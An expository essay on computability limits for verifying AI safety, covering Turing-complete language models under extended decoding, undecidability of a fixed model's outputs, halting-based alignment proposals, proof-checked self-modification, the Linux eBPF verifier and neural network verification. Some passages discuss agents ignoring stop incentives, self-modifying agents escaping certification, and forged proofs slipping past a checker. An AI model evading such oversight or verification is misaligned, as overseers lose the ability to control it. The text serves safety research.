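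Yet Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. This is compatible with Li and Wang's result because Li and Wang adjust the signals that mark each token's position whenever the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues keep the entire network fixed as the text gets longer. At fixed precision, the position signals eventually repeat, and the attention weight on one token among very many can round down to zero. They conclude that no such network can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length.

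Cui and colleagues think that researchers have often confused these two settings. Most proofs that "transformers are Turing-complete" describe a family of models, with a larger window or greater precision for longer inputs, whereas a company deploys one model. For one model, they argue, the power of the system depends mostly on how the surrounding software handles text that doesn't fit in the window. Drawing on their own proofs and earlier ones, they compare several methods:

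| What the software does | The most that the whole system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | What a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do |
| Reads from the front of the text, deletes one token there and appends one at the end | What a machine with memory proportional to its input can do |
| The same, but sometimes appends two tokens | Everything a Turing machine can do |
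| Lets the model read and write a separate memory | Everything a Turing machine can do |
| Runs Python programs on request | Everything a Turing machine can do, whatever the model is |

The differences are large. For example, a system that only summarises what it has read can't check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, because its memory can't hold enough of the first text while it reads the second.

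### Lag systems

The method that sometimes appends two tokens copies a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, appends that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. It stops when it writes a halting symbol or when no rule matches.

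Here is a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time and has H as its halting symbol:

- aa → a
- ab → bb
- ba → b
- bb → H

If the string is aab, the system reads aa, appends a, and deletes the first a, which leaves aba. It then reads ab, appends bb, and deletes the first a, which leaves babb. The next strings are abbb, bbbbb and bbbbH, and then the system stops. But if the string is aaa, the system appends an a and deletes an a at every step, so the string never changes and the system runs forever.

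Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how to turn any Turing machine into a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time. The system's string holds the contents of the machine's tape. Some rules move the front symbol to the back unchanged, which rotates the string so that every square of the tape comes to the front in turn. The symbol for the square the machine is reading also records the machine's state.

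When a symbol reaches the front, the system can also read the symbol to its right. This makes it easy to move the Turing machine left, because the rules can check whether the right-hand neighbour is passing the state to the front symbol. Moving right is much harder because the system can't read the left-hand neighbour, so the rules have to send signals around the string many times. For a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n steps and a right move usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. If n is 100, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move usually takes 980,400.

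Almost all the rules append a single symbol, which keeps the string the same length. The exceptions append two symbols, and they apply when the Turing machine moves past the end of the tape it has used so far and needs a blank square. Without these exceptions the string could never grow, so the system would have a fixed amount of memory and could not be universal.

Extended autoregressive decoding makes a language model behave like a Lag system. The software stores a text of any length and shows the model only a small window of symbols at the front. When the model produces one or two symbols and then a stop signal, the software adds the new symbols to the end of the text and moves the window forward by one symbol. In ordinary decoding, new text comes directly after what the model has just read. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that their arrangement "might seem peculiar", since developers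 train models to continue the passage in front of them.

### Checking every rule

To prove that a particular model is universal, Schuurmans and colleagues started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. They converted it into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols and represented each symbol by a pair of tokens. They listed all the rules in a system prompt, a fixed text that the model receives before every input. When they gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 the left side of each rule, it produced the correct right side in all 2,027 cases.

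Lewandowski and colleagues reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Only 14 of the rules append two symbols. They first tested a later version of Gemini, but Google withdrew it, so outsiders could no longer check the result. They therefore repeated the work with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search revised the system prompt whenever the model got rules wrong, until Llama applied all 1,857 correctly.

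The few thousand tests cover every input that the model will receive in the simulation. However long the stored text becomes, the model receives only the system prompt and two symbols at a time, and the list of rules covers every pair of symbols that can come up. Without this limit on inputs, passing the tests would normally prove very little, because the model could still fail on an input that nobody tried. If the stored text matches the Lag system's string at one step and the model applies the right rule, the two also match at the next step, so by induction they match at every step.

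Testing each rule once is enough only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, ensures this if any other sources of randomness are also fixed. If the system instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of a mistake would grow with each step. A model that applied the right rule 99.9999% of the time would have less than a 40% chance of completing 980,400 steps without a mistake, which is the number of steps needed for one move to the right on a string of 100 symbols.

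The proof shows that the model together with this software is universal. The model just looks up rules in its prompt while the software supplies the memory, but a Turing machine's table of rules isn't universal without its tape either. The software only moves text around and could not run programs by itself. A user only has to translate a program and its input into the right symbols and let the system run, which meets the standard for simulating any program. The same model is not universal in a chat program that ends conversations at a maximum length.

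We can learn little from the proof about how well a model reasons. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that inherent computational limits are not the cause when language models fail at planning or logic, so in principle a better prompt would fix the problem. This is correct for a system with unlimited text, but a prompt that needs nearly a million lookups to move a tape head by one square does not help in practice. Cui and colleagues point out that a Turing-complete model may still be unable to learn a solution or apply it reliably.

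### Undecidable questions about one fixed model

These results do allow us to prove that a question about a single, existing language model is undecidable. The 15-state machine has a state called J, and it halts only when it is in state J and reads a 1. One symbol of the Lag system represents exactly this situation. We can call it J1. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program P and input x. An always-halting program can translate them into a starting tape for the 15-state machine, which then halts if and only if P halts on x.
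2. Write this tape as text, using the pair of tokens that represents each symbol.
3. Run the prompted model on the text with extended autoregressive decoding. It emits J1 if and only if P halts on x.
4. An algorithm that could decide which texts eventually make the model emit J1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such algorithm.

The model, the system prompt and the surrounding software stay the same, and only the user's text varies. This makes the argument stronger than the one in *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post which claims that no algorithm could tell whether a language model will ever output a sentence advocating violence. The post uses the same kind of reduction as HaltHarm, but constructs a new "language model" for each program and input, so it leaves open whether we could predict what one particular model, such as Llama 4, will write.

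J1 itself is a meaningless, harmless pair of tokens. The system would become agent B, whose harmful inputs are undecidable, only if someone connected it to a device that does harm whenever J1 appears.

Lewandowski and colleagues write that universality guarantees "the existence of a prompt for any computable behaviour". In their proof, the computation is written as a long string of code symbols that only someone with the key can interpret. The proof therefore doesn't establish that some prompt can defeat any safety training, for example by making Llama write out dangerous instructions in English.

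### Limits on length

In practice the text can't grow forever. If a company stops its model after m tokens, the system, like agent C with its step limit, is not universal, and the question of which prompts lead to J1 becomes decidable.

A realistic limit would also end most simulations almost immediately. Each step of the Lag system produces at least two tokens, so moving right once on a string of 100 symbols takes nearly two million tokens. As with the capped agent, though, the limit has to cover all sessions together.

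Finding out whether any prompt leads to a given output takes much more work. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines a similar problem for transformers that read a text in one pass and then accept or reject it. The problem is to determine whether a given transformer accepts any text. No algorithm can do this for all such transformers, even if their precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length. It is also decidable for texts of any length if the transformers use fixed-precision arithmetic and position signals that repeat at regular intervals, though the known method may take exponential time or longer.

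Some arguments about AI safety leave out these limits from the start. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) represents a language model as a Turing machine with separate tapes for its weights, its input and its working. The machine adds to its input at each step until it writes an end token. A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, so an undecidability result about this machine doesn't automatically apply to a model whose provider limits the length of its text.

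### Universality before training

In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured that a language model with random weights is already universal with probability close to 1, a conjecture they called "admittedly extreme". On this view, training only makes a model's inputs and outputs understandable to people.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on networks that use attention, recurrent networks, and networks that adjust some of their own parameters as they read. They gave each network random weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained only a codebook. The codebook has an encoder that turns each symbol into a list of numbers for the network to read, and a decoder that turns the network's output back into a symbol. With lists of 64 numbers, they tried 30 random starting points for each type of network and always found a codebook with which the network applied all 1,857 rules correctly.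 The search took at most 20,000 rounds of training and sometimes only about 1,000.

Some of the information about the 1,857 rules must be in the codebook, since random weights can't be tailored to a machine that the researchers happened to choose. The codebook has plenty of room for it, with 249 lists of 64 numbers, or nearly 16,000 numbers in total. With Llama, the same information was in the system prompt. The codebook is still a fixed and simple encoding, because it translates one symbol at a time and stays the same for every program. It can't combine two symbols into one answer, so the network has to do that.

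Ninety successful runs on small networks support the conjecture but don't prove it for every type of network. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that an even simpler system is universal. With extended autoregressive decoding, a 4-gram model, which is a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, can simulate any Turing machine.

Universality therefore can't be what distinguishes a superintelligence or makes it dangerous. If universality were enough to make a system impossible to contain, a network of random numbers would be impossible to contain too. A defender of the containment argument could reply that random networks are harmless because they have no goals and nobody acts on their output, while a superintelligence would have goals and ways of achieving them. That is a sensible reason to worry more about superintelligence, but it depends on goals and influence rather than universality,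 which both could have.

Training does affect what Lewandowski and colleagues call programmability, or how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. An untrained network needs a specially constructed codebook, while a trained model responds to instructions in English. This matters for the different senses of the universality premise because both networks can simulate any program under extended decoding, but only the trained one is likely to be given programs in ordinary use. A user can paste a program in and ask the trained model to work through it.

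### Agents that can run code

An agent can be universal without unlimited decoding if it has a memory outside the model. Qiao and colleagues describe agents in which one transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools copy text to and from the memory. They proved that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that simulates it, one step per cycle. An agent that simulates a universal Turing machine is therefore universal.

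They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. The agent repeatedly chose an operation, worked it out, and wrote the result back into the expression. On the longest expressions, it was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one go, depending on which of three models they used. Even so, agents based on one model, GLM4.5-air, got about one expression in six wrong overall. A system that makes mistakes this often could not carry out a long program reliably.

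An agent that can run code avoids this problem because an ordinary interpreter executes the program. Cui and colleagues note that if the software around a model can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the model. In 2026 many developers use such agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which write programs and run them on the user's computer. All three can also summarise earlier parts of a long conversation. Summarising alone would leave them with a fixed amount of memory, but the programs they run can also use the computer's memory and disk.

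These agents come close to accepting any program as input. A user can give one a file to run, or the agent may download a project and run its installation scripts. The agent might still refuse to run a program that looked malicious, and the software around it might stop any program that took too long.

The agent often uses the results to decide what to do next. Suppose a developer tells an agent to run a project's tests and publish the new version when they finish. The tests can be any program. If the agent waits for them as long as necessary, it publishes the new version if and only if that program halts, so no algorithm can predict for every project whether the agent will publish. This agent is like agent B, except that it publishes where agent B causes harm. If the tests had a time limit, it would be like agent C instead.

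## Agents built only from programs that halt

A time limit can make an agent's behaviour decidable, as it would for the agent that waits for a project's tests before publishing. Writing in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025, Melo and colleagues want every advanced AI system to have a time limit or some other guarantee that it will stop. They accept that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned, by which they mean that its outputs always pass a given test. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts already known to be aligned, and make sure that the result always halts, instead of trying to align arbitrary systems after the fact.

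### Building from proven parts

The test is a program called the judge, which takes an input and the system's output and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a judge that captures human values and ask only whether a system satisfies it.

The developer starts with a finite set of models that provably satisfy the judge, and a finite set of operations that provably preserve this property. Any system built from those models with those operations also satisfies the judge. There are infinitely many such systems, and nobody has to check them afterwards, because the steps used to build each one prove that it satisfies the judge.

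Programs that always halt can be combined into larger programs that also always halt. If two programs always halt, so does a program that runs the first and passes its result to the second. A loop that repeats a halting program a fixed number of times also halts, and so does any finite stack of neural-network layers.

This approach can also guarantee simple properties of outputs. The paper's example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training alone doesn't stop the network from outputting 1.3. If the developer adds a last step that moves every answer into the range 0 to 1, the output is always a valid probability, however badly the training went.

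Harmlessness is harder to preserve than halting when programs are combined. A program that writes chemical recipes does no harm by itself, and neither does a laboratory robot with no recipe to follow, but if someone connects them, they could make a poison. The paper's only general operation for alignment is to replace any output that the judge rejects, so alignment depends mostly on how well the judge identifies harmful outputs.

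### Checking every input

Exhaustively checking a feed-forward network, in which data pass through each layer only once, means running the network and the judge on all 2^L possible inputs of L bits.

L is large even for small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which researchers test verification tools. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, take only five numbers as input. If each number has 32 bits, L is 160 and there are about 10^48 inputs. A computer that tested 10^15 inputs per second would need more than 10^25 years to test them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. At 8 bits each, L is 24,576, and the number of possible pictures has 7,399 digits.

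Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for around 2^80 cases and avoid numbers like 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 cases at 10^15 per second would take about 38 years. But 80 bits can hold only ten letters of plain text, so a system small enough to check this way could not take in most sentences.

### What halting leaves open

An agent built from programs that halt may still run forever if it runs them in a loop. A company can stop its language model after a fixed number of tokens, but nothing ensures that an agent that calls the model repeatedly will ever stop. Some developers add loops on purpose, for example by appending the word "Wait" whenever a model would otherwise finish, to make it reason longer.

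As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole run, or some other mechanism that eventually forces the system into a final state it cannot leave. They would keep the number of final states to about 32 so that human specialists could examine each one.

They also suggest giving the agent a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, which works whatever the agent's goals are. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop, but an agent that had learned some other goal in training might ignore it, and that possibility is the problem the paper is meant to solve.

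The paper goes on to claim that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties, including alignment. That is false in general, as the earlier total program that runs another program for n steps shows. Here it is as an agent, with T standing for any Turing machine that starts on a blank tape:

- Agent D receives a whole number n and runs T for n steps. If T has halted by then, D outputs "harm". Otherwise it outputs "safe".

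D halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them if and only if T never halts. So no algorithm can decide for every T whether D is always safe.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to limit the inputs. If n can't be larger than N, running D once, on N, is enough, because a machine that halts earlier will also have halted by step N. For numbers of up to 64 bits, this run takes about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, or 58 years at ten billion steps per second. The other way is to prove that T never halts. If T only moves right forever, the proof takes one line and covers every n.

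The paper's claim is true if one time limit applies to all inputs. Agent D has no such limit, since it runs longer for larger n. An agent that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, including any it receives while running. Only finitely many inputs can affect what it does, so its safety is decidable. Halting on every input is therefore not enough for what Melo and colleagues want, but a step counter for the whole run would be. They add that such a counter makes the alignment question decidable but does not guarantee that the answer is "yes".

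### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. His first argument relies on a theorem the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a set of airports with the relation "has a direct flight to". A first-order sentence, such as "every airport has a direct flight to some airport", describes a structure using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that, if the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects, no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

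The proof turns each Turing machine M into a sentence that describes a complete run of M on a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence has four parts:

1. The moments and squares are in order, like the rows and columns of a table.
2. The first row shows the starting tape.
3. Each later row follows from the one before by M's rules.
4. In some row, M has halted.

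Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M halts. So the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure if and only if M runs forever. A program that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would eventually confirm, for each machine that runs forever, that it never halts, and no program can do that for all such machines.

From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure but not for all possible finite hardware. Agent D illustrates his point, since each n is a finite case that anyone can check, but there are infinitely many of them.

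This is a fair reply to the claim that halting is enough, but when applied to a particular agent it has the same gap as the containment argument. The theorem covers all sentences as well as all finite structures, while one agent and one safety requirement give a single sentence, which may be easy to prove true in every finite structure.

He considers all finite hardware because, he argues, a self-modifying agent might turn into any configuration next. But if developers set a permanent limit on an agent's memory, the number of configurations is finite.

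He also argues that checking safety requirements written in a sufficiently expressive logic is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, even for a fixed finite structure. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, for example its square or cube, and a problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. He infers that some requirements take exponential time to check, on the standard assumption that PSPACE is different from P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. But that assumption only rules out checking them all in polynomial time, so methods slower than that but faster than exponential remain possible.

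This kind of hardness is also a property of families of problems. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess as an example. The hardness result concerns N by N boards as N grows, so it doesn't apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board size. Ordinary chess is difficult because it has around 10^44 positions. A developer should ask how large the particular agent's state space is and whether its structure allows shortcuts.

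He sums up his results about fixed systems as a trilemma. No verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and fast all at once. This is convincing for a method that has to handle every system. But a developer can give up completeness and accept a verifier that rejects some safe agents.

### Whether safety survives self-modification

The second argument is about agents that rewrite their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita represents a method of self-modification as an always-halting procedure Φ, which turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). Let P be a semantic property, such as some kind of safety, that a program lacks if it never halts on any input. His theorem assumes that:

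- what the successor computes depends only on what x computes, and not on how x's code is written;
- if x never halts on any input, its successor lacks P;
- at least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it.

Then no algorithm can decide for every program x whether the modification leaves its status unchanged, meaning that x and Φ(x) either both have P or both lack it. This follows from Rice's theorem because keeping the same status is a non-trivial semantic property of x. It is non-trivial because the program that never halts keeps its status and the program that loses P does not.

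Like Rice's theorem, this theorem is about all programs and leaves open what we can know about one agent. A corollary makes two further claims, neither of which follows from this theorem. The claims are that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to have P will still have it after the next modification, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes.

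His own example refutes the first inference. P is the property of halting on every input, and the successor of x does what x does on input 0 but runs forever on every other input, so no successor has P. If we know that a program has P, we can therefore always predict correctly that its successor will lack it. But nobody can decide in this example which programs have P to begin with.

The second claim fails for a simple counting program. Suppose each program prints an integer, and a program is safe if it always halts and never prints 0. Each modification adds 1 to the number printed. All the theorem's assumptions hold, since a program that never halts still never halts after being modified, and a safe program that prints −1 becomes an unsafe one that prints 0. But an agent that starts by printing 1 will go on to print 2, 3, 4 and so on. It never stops changing, and we can prove that it will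 always be safe.

A different example does support a version of the first claim. Suppose an agent carries the text of a Turing machine T without running it, and its next modification will turn it into agent D for that T. The agent is harmless now, whatever T is, but after the modification it will be harmless if and only if T never halts. No algorithm can decide for every T whether the agent will stay harmless. But each T gives a different agent, and for some of them the answer is obvious. A developer who couldn't work out the answer could refuse to allow the modification.

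### Successors that carry a proof

An agent can be designed to reject changes to its program by default. Suppose it has a checker that it cannot alter or bypass. To replace its program, the agent must submit the new program along with a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the new program is safe. The checker installs the new program only if every line of the proof follows from the system's rules. Otherwise the old program keeps running. If the first program is safe and the formal system proves only true statements, then by induction every later program is safe too.

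The checker only has to verify a finite proof, which is a mechanical process that always ends. It doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply here because no safe program has an unsafe successor, contrary to his third assumption.

He discusses the arrangement, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code when they apply it to ordinary programs. He accepts that the checker can be fast, but objects that the agent will be unable to take safe steps whose proofs are too long. This is a real limitation, and it also rules out safe successors that have no proof in the chosen system or whose proofs nobody finds.

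Elsewhere he argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on. His reason is that a weaker verifier can inspect an agent's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and the agent could misbehave on the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the one-sentence proof that agent A is harmless does. A program that checks such proofs can also be far simpler than the agent that finds them.

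The agent can improve the checker only within limits. The formal system cannot prove its own consistency, for the same reason that ZF cannot, so it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent could use the system to show that a faster checker accepts exactly the same proofs, but not that those proofs are trustworthy or that a stronger system would be. People have to take that on trust at the start. They also have to trust that the checker has no bugs and that the formal definition of "safe" means what they intended.

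### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux already applies a similar restriction to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can add to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and memory. They are used mostly for networking, monitoring and security. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the computer or expose its data, so before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a verifier checks that it uses memory safely and halts on every input.

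*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains how the verifier works. The verifier follows every path through the program that it cannot rule out, and keeps a range of possible values for each register, a slot that holds one number. If a register holds something between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the range becomes 12 to 16. If the program takes a branch only when the register exceeds 10, a range of 5 to 15 shrinks to 11 to 15 on that branch. The verifier accepts the program only if every path it explores passes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most one million instructions per program, so the verifier itself always stops.

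The verifier can do this without solving the halting problem because it may reject safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example. A program has 800 bytes of space. It writes a first block of u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then a second block of at most 800 − u bytes directly after it. The second block can never go past byte 800, since u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier stores separate ranges for the second block's starting point and length, both 0 to 800, and doesn't record that the maximum length depends on the starting point. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the block could end anywhere from 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program.

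False rejections can do damage. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a case in which computers running the networking tool Cilium restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs, and a whole cluster lost its connections. This happened because the verifier could keep exploring paths that no program would ever take, such as one that required a register containing 15 to be at most 10. Their fix detects these contradictions and slows the verifier by about 1.5%.

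Two research projects let users supply the missing proofs. When the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it outputs the condition under which the step would go wrong. A solver outside the kernel then searches for a proof that this condition is impossible, and a small checker inside the kernel checks the proof. For the program with two blocks, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. With this method, the kernel has accepted thousands of safe programs it previously rejected.

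It also makes safety depend on the checker. When Cai and colleagues analysed the existing one, which had about 5,000 lines of code, they found 13 bugs, including unchecked steps and invalid rules of inference. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program past the check. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the condition is impossible, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input. Users still have to trust the part of the kernel that writes down the condition, the compiler, and several other components.

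A third approach is closer to what Melo and colleagues recommend. Priya (2025) notes in *BeePL* that researchers have found the existing verifier too strict with some programs and too lenient with others. BeePL is a language for writing eBPF programs, and its rules limit how a programmer can combine the parts of a program. Priya proves that every program that obeys these rules uses memory safely and halts.

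All these methods prove much less than that a program is harmless. A program that discarded every incoming message could pass, because it would use memory correctly and halt. They work because people have defined memory safety exactly, which nobody has done for harm.

### Verifying neural networks

Similar techniques work on neural networks without trying all 2^L inputs. A tool starts with a range for each input and calculates the ranges of values each layer can output. If the final ranges contain no forbidden output, the tool has proved the property for every input in the starting ranges.

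As in the kernel, calculating ranges separately can lose information. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) twice, by different routes, and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0. But if x is between 0 and 1, each route has a range of 0 to 1, and subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 1. If the tool divides the range of x into quarters and treats each separately, the calculated output stays between −0.25 and 0.25. The best tools combine more precise ranges with such splitting, which can take a very long time.

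Some difficult cases are unavoidable. One of the competition's benchmarks, designed by Edoardo Manino, encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs, and some input produces a forbidden output if and only if the formula can be satisfied. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so if a tool could check every such network in polynomial time, P would equal NP. This result applies to a family of networks, and many networks that people actually use are easier to check.

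Ladner and colleagues list the sizes of the networks in the 2026 competition, which include these:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Classifying larger pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

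*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, which already included VGG16. In 2026 the competition grew to 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

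Most of these problems concern a small region around one input. For the vision transformers, the task is to determine whether the network still classifies a given picture correctly if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its full range. Each picture needs its own proof. One classifier, trained with a method that makes networks easier to verify, labels 84% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of all the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and stays correct under changes of up to 2/255. Another benchmark, for small control systems, covers every state within set limits, but its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

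Eight of the 13 tools that took part in 2026 made at least one mistake, either giving a wrong answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one, and an unfinished tool called Agate made 955. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are much larger. Llama-4-17B-128E, which Lewandowski and colleagues showed to be universal, has about 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGG16. In the competition's one benchmark about language, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools verify only the small network, not the language model.

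## Limiting what the agent receives

Verification tools cannot yet handle programs as large as language models. A developer who can't simplify an agent's program may still be able to control its inputs. This can work even for a universal machine, because predicting its behavior is undecidable only if its inputs are varied enough.

### Three sets of inputs

Suppose a universal machine receives a program P and an input x, runs P on x, and opens a valve if P halts with output 1. The developer lets in only pairs from some set S and wants an algorithm that predicts, for each pair in S, whether the valve will open. Such an algorithm exists for some choices of S but not for others.

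If S is a finite list, such an algorithm always exists, because a table of answers is enough. But someone has to fill in the table, and nobody can currently do that if one program on the list runs Antihydra and then outputs 1.

The second set comes from 1967, when Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language called LOOP. A LOOP program works on whole numbers in named registers and has only five kinds of instruction:

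- X = Y copies the number in Y into X.
- X = X + 1 adds one.
- X = 0 resets X to zero.
- LOOP X starts a block of instructions that the machine repeats X times.
- END closes the block.

The machine reads X once, on entering the loop, and later changes to X don't affect the number of repetitions. So the program "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END" doubles X. If X is 5, the machine adds one five times and stops at 10. If it reread X before each repetition, the limit would rise every time and the loop would never end.

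Every LOOP program halts, so the developer can predict what the valve will do by running the program. The restriction still allows a fairly wide range of functions, since LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions.

Meyer and Ritchie showed how to calculate a limit on a LOOP program's running time from its text. If a program has k instructions and no loop inside another, it takes at most about 2^k times its largest input. With loops nested two deep, the limit is a tower of k twos with the input on top. They admit that such limits have little practical value. A program that needed the limit for seven levels "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because on inputs above 2 it would outlast the galaxy. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program with loops nested three deep, whether its running time stays within the limit for two. Restricting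 inputs to LOOP programs therefore makes the valve predictable but leaves some questions about those programs undecidable.

Finally, if S contains all strings, predicting the valve is as hard as the halting problem. Given any program and input, someone can write a second program that runs the first on that input and then outputs 1, which it does only if the first program halts.

### Two conditions on a useful restriction

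A restriction is useful only if algorithms can check whether an input belongs to S and decide what the machine will do with any input in S. The LOOP language meets both conditions. To check membership, a program only has to confirm that every line is one of the five instructions and that each LOOP has a matching END.

Letting in exactly the programs that halt would require the developer to solve the halting problem, since each program would have to be checked for whether it halts. This set would meet the second condition, because the developer could run any permitted program and wait for the result.

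A developer can come close to admitting all the programs that halt, and no others, by asking the sender to find and supply a proof that P halts on x. Checking a proof is mechanical, and every halting program has one, because a complete record of the run counts as a proof.

| Inputs allowed | Membership can be checked | Behaviour can be decided |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Yes | Yes |
| LOOP programs | Yes | Yes |
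| All strings | Yes | No |
| Programs that halt on their input | No | Yes |
| The same, each with a proof that it halts | Yes | Yes |

### The state of the world as input

Half of Assumption 2 in the containment argument is that the agent's input D includes everything a universal machine can execute, which in effect sets S to all strings. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the agent needs to take in the state of the world when working on problems such as epidemics.

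Complex data need not be a program, though. A weather-forecasting system takes in millions of temperature and pressure readings and does arithmetic on them. If a faulty thermometer sent the binary code of HaltHarm, the system would treat it as an unusual temperature reading. Much of what an agent needs to know about an epidemic is similar, such as daily case counts for each district.

The assumption is more plausible for an agent that does everything a human researcher does. It would read papers and emails and want to run other people's software. But it wouldn't have to run every program for as long as the program took. A simulation of an epidemic over 365 days, for example, is a loop of fixed length, which LOOP allows. So the need for rich data doesn't justify the assumption by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues would have to show that the agent must treat whatever it receives as a program,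 and they don't try to.

### Data that acts as a program

Keeping data and programs apart is harder than the thermometer example suggests. Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that they are not fundamentally distinct, because "information only has meaning in its interpretation". Whether a text is a program depends on what reads it, and some systems are universal even though nobody designed them to be.

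Rule 110 updates a row of 0s and 1s. At each step, all the cells update at once. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. A single 1 among 0s grows into 11, then 111, then 1101. Yet *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to turn any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row that eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts.

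*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the two parts of the proof that Rule 110 is universal. The first part shows that some cyclic tag system is universal. Such a system cycles through a fixed list of strings as it reads a row of Ys and Ns from the front, and whenever it reads a Y, it adds the current string to the end of the row. The second part shows that Rule 110 can simulate this system with small patterns that travel along its row of cells and collide. The starting row of cells needs a repeating pattern that extends forever on both sides, so Rule 110 is universal only in the weak sense.

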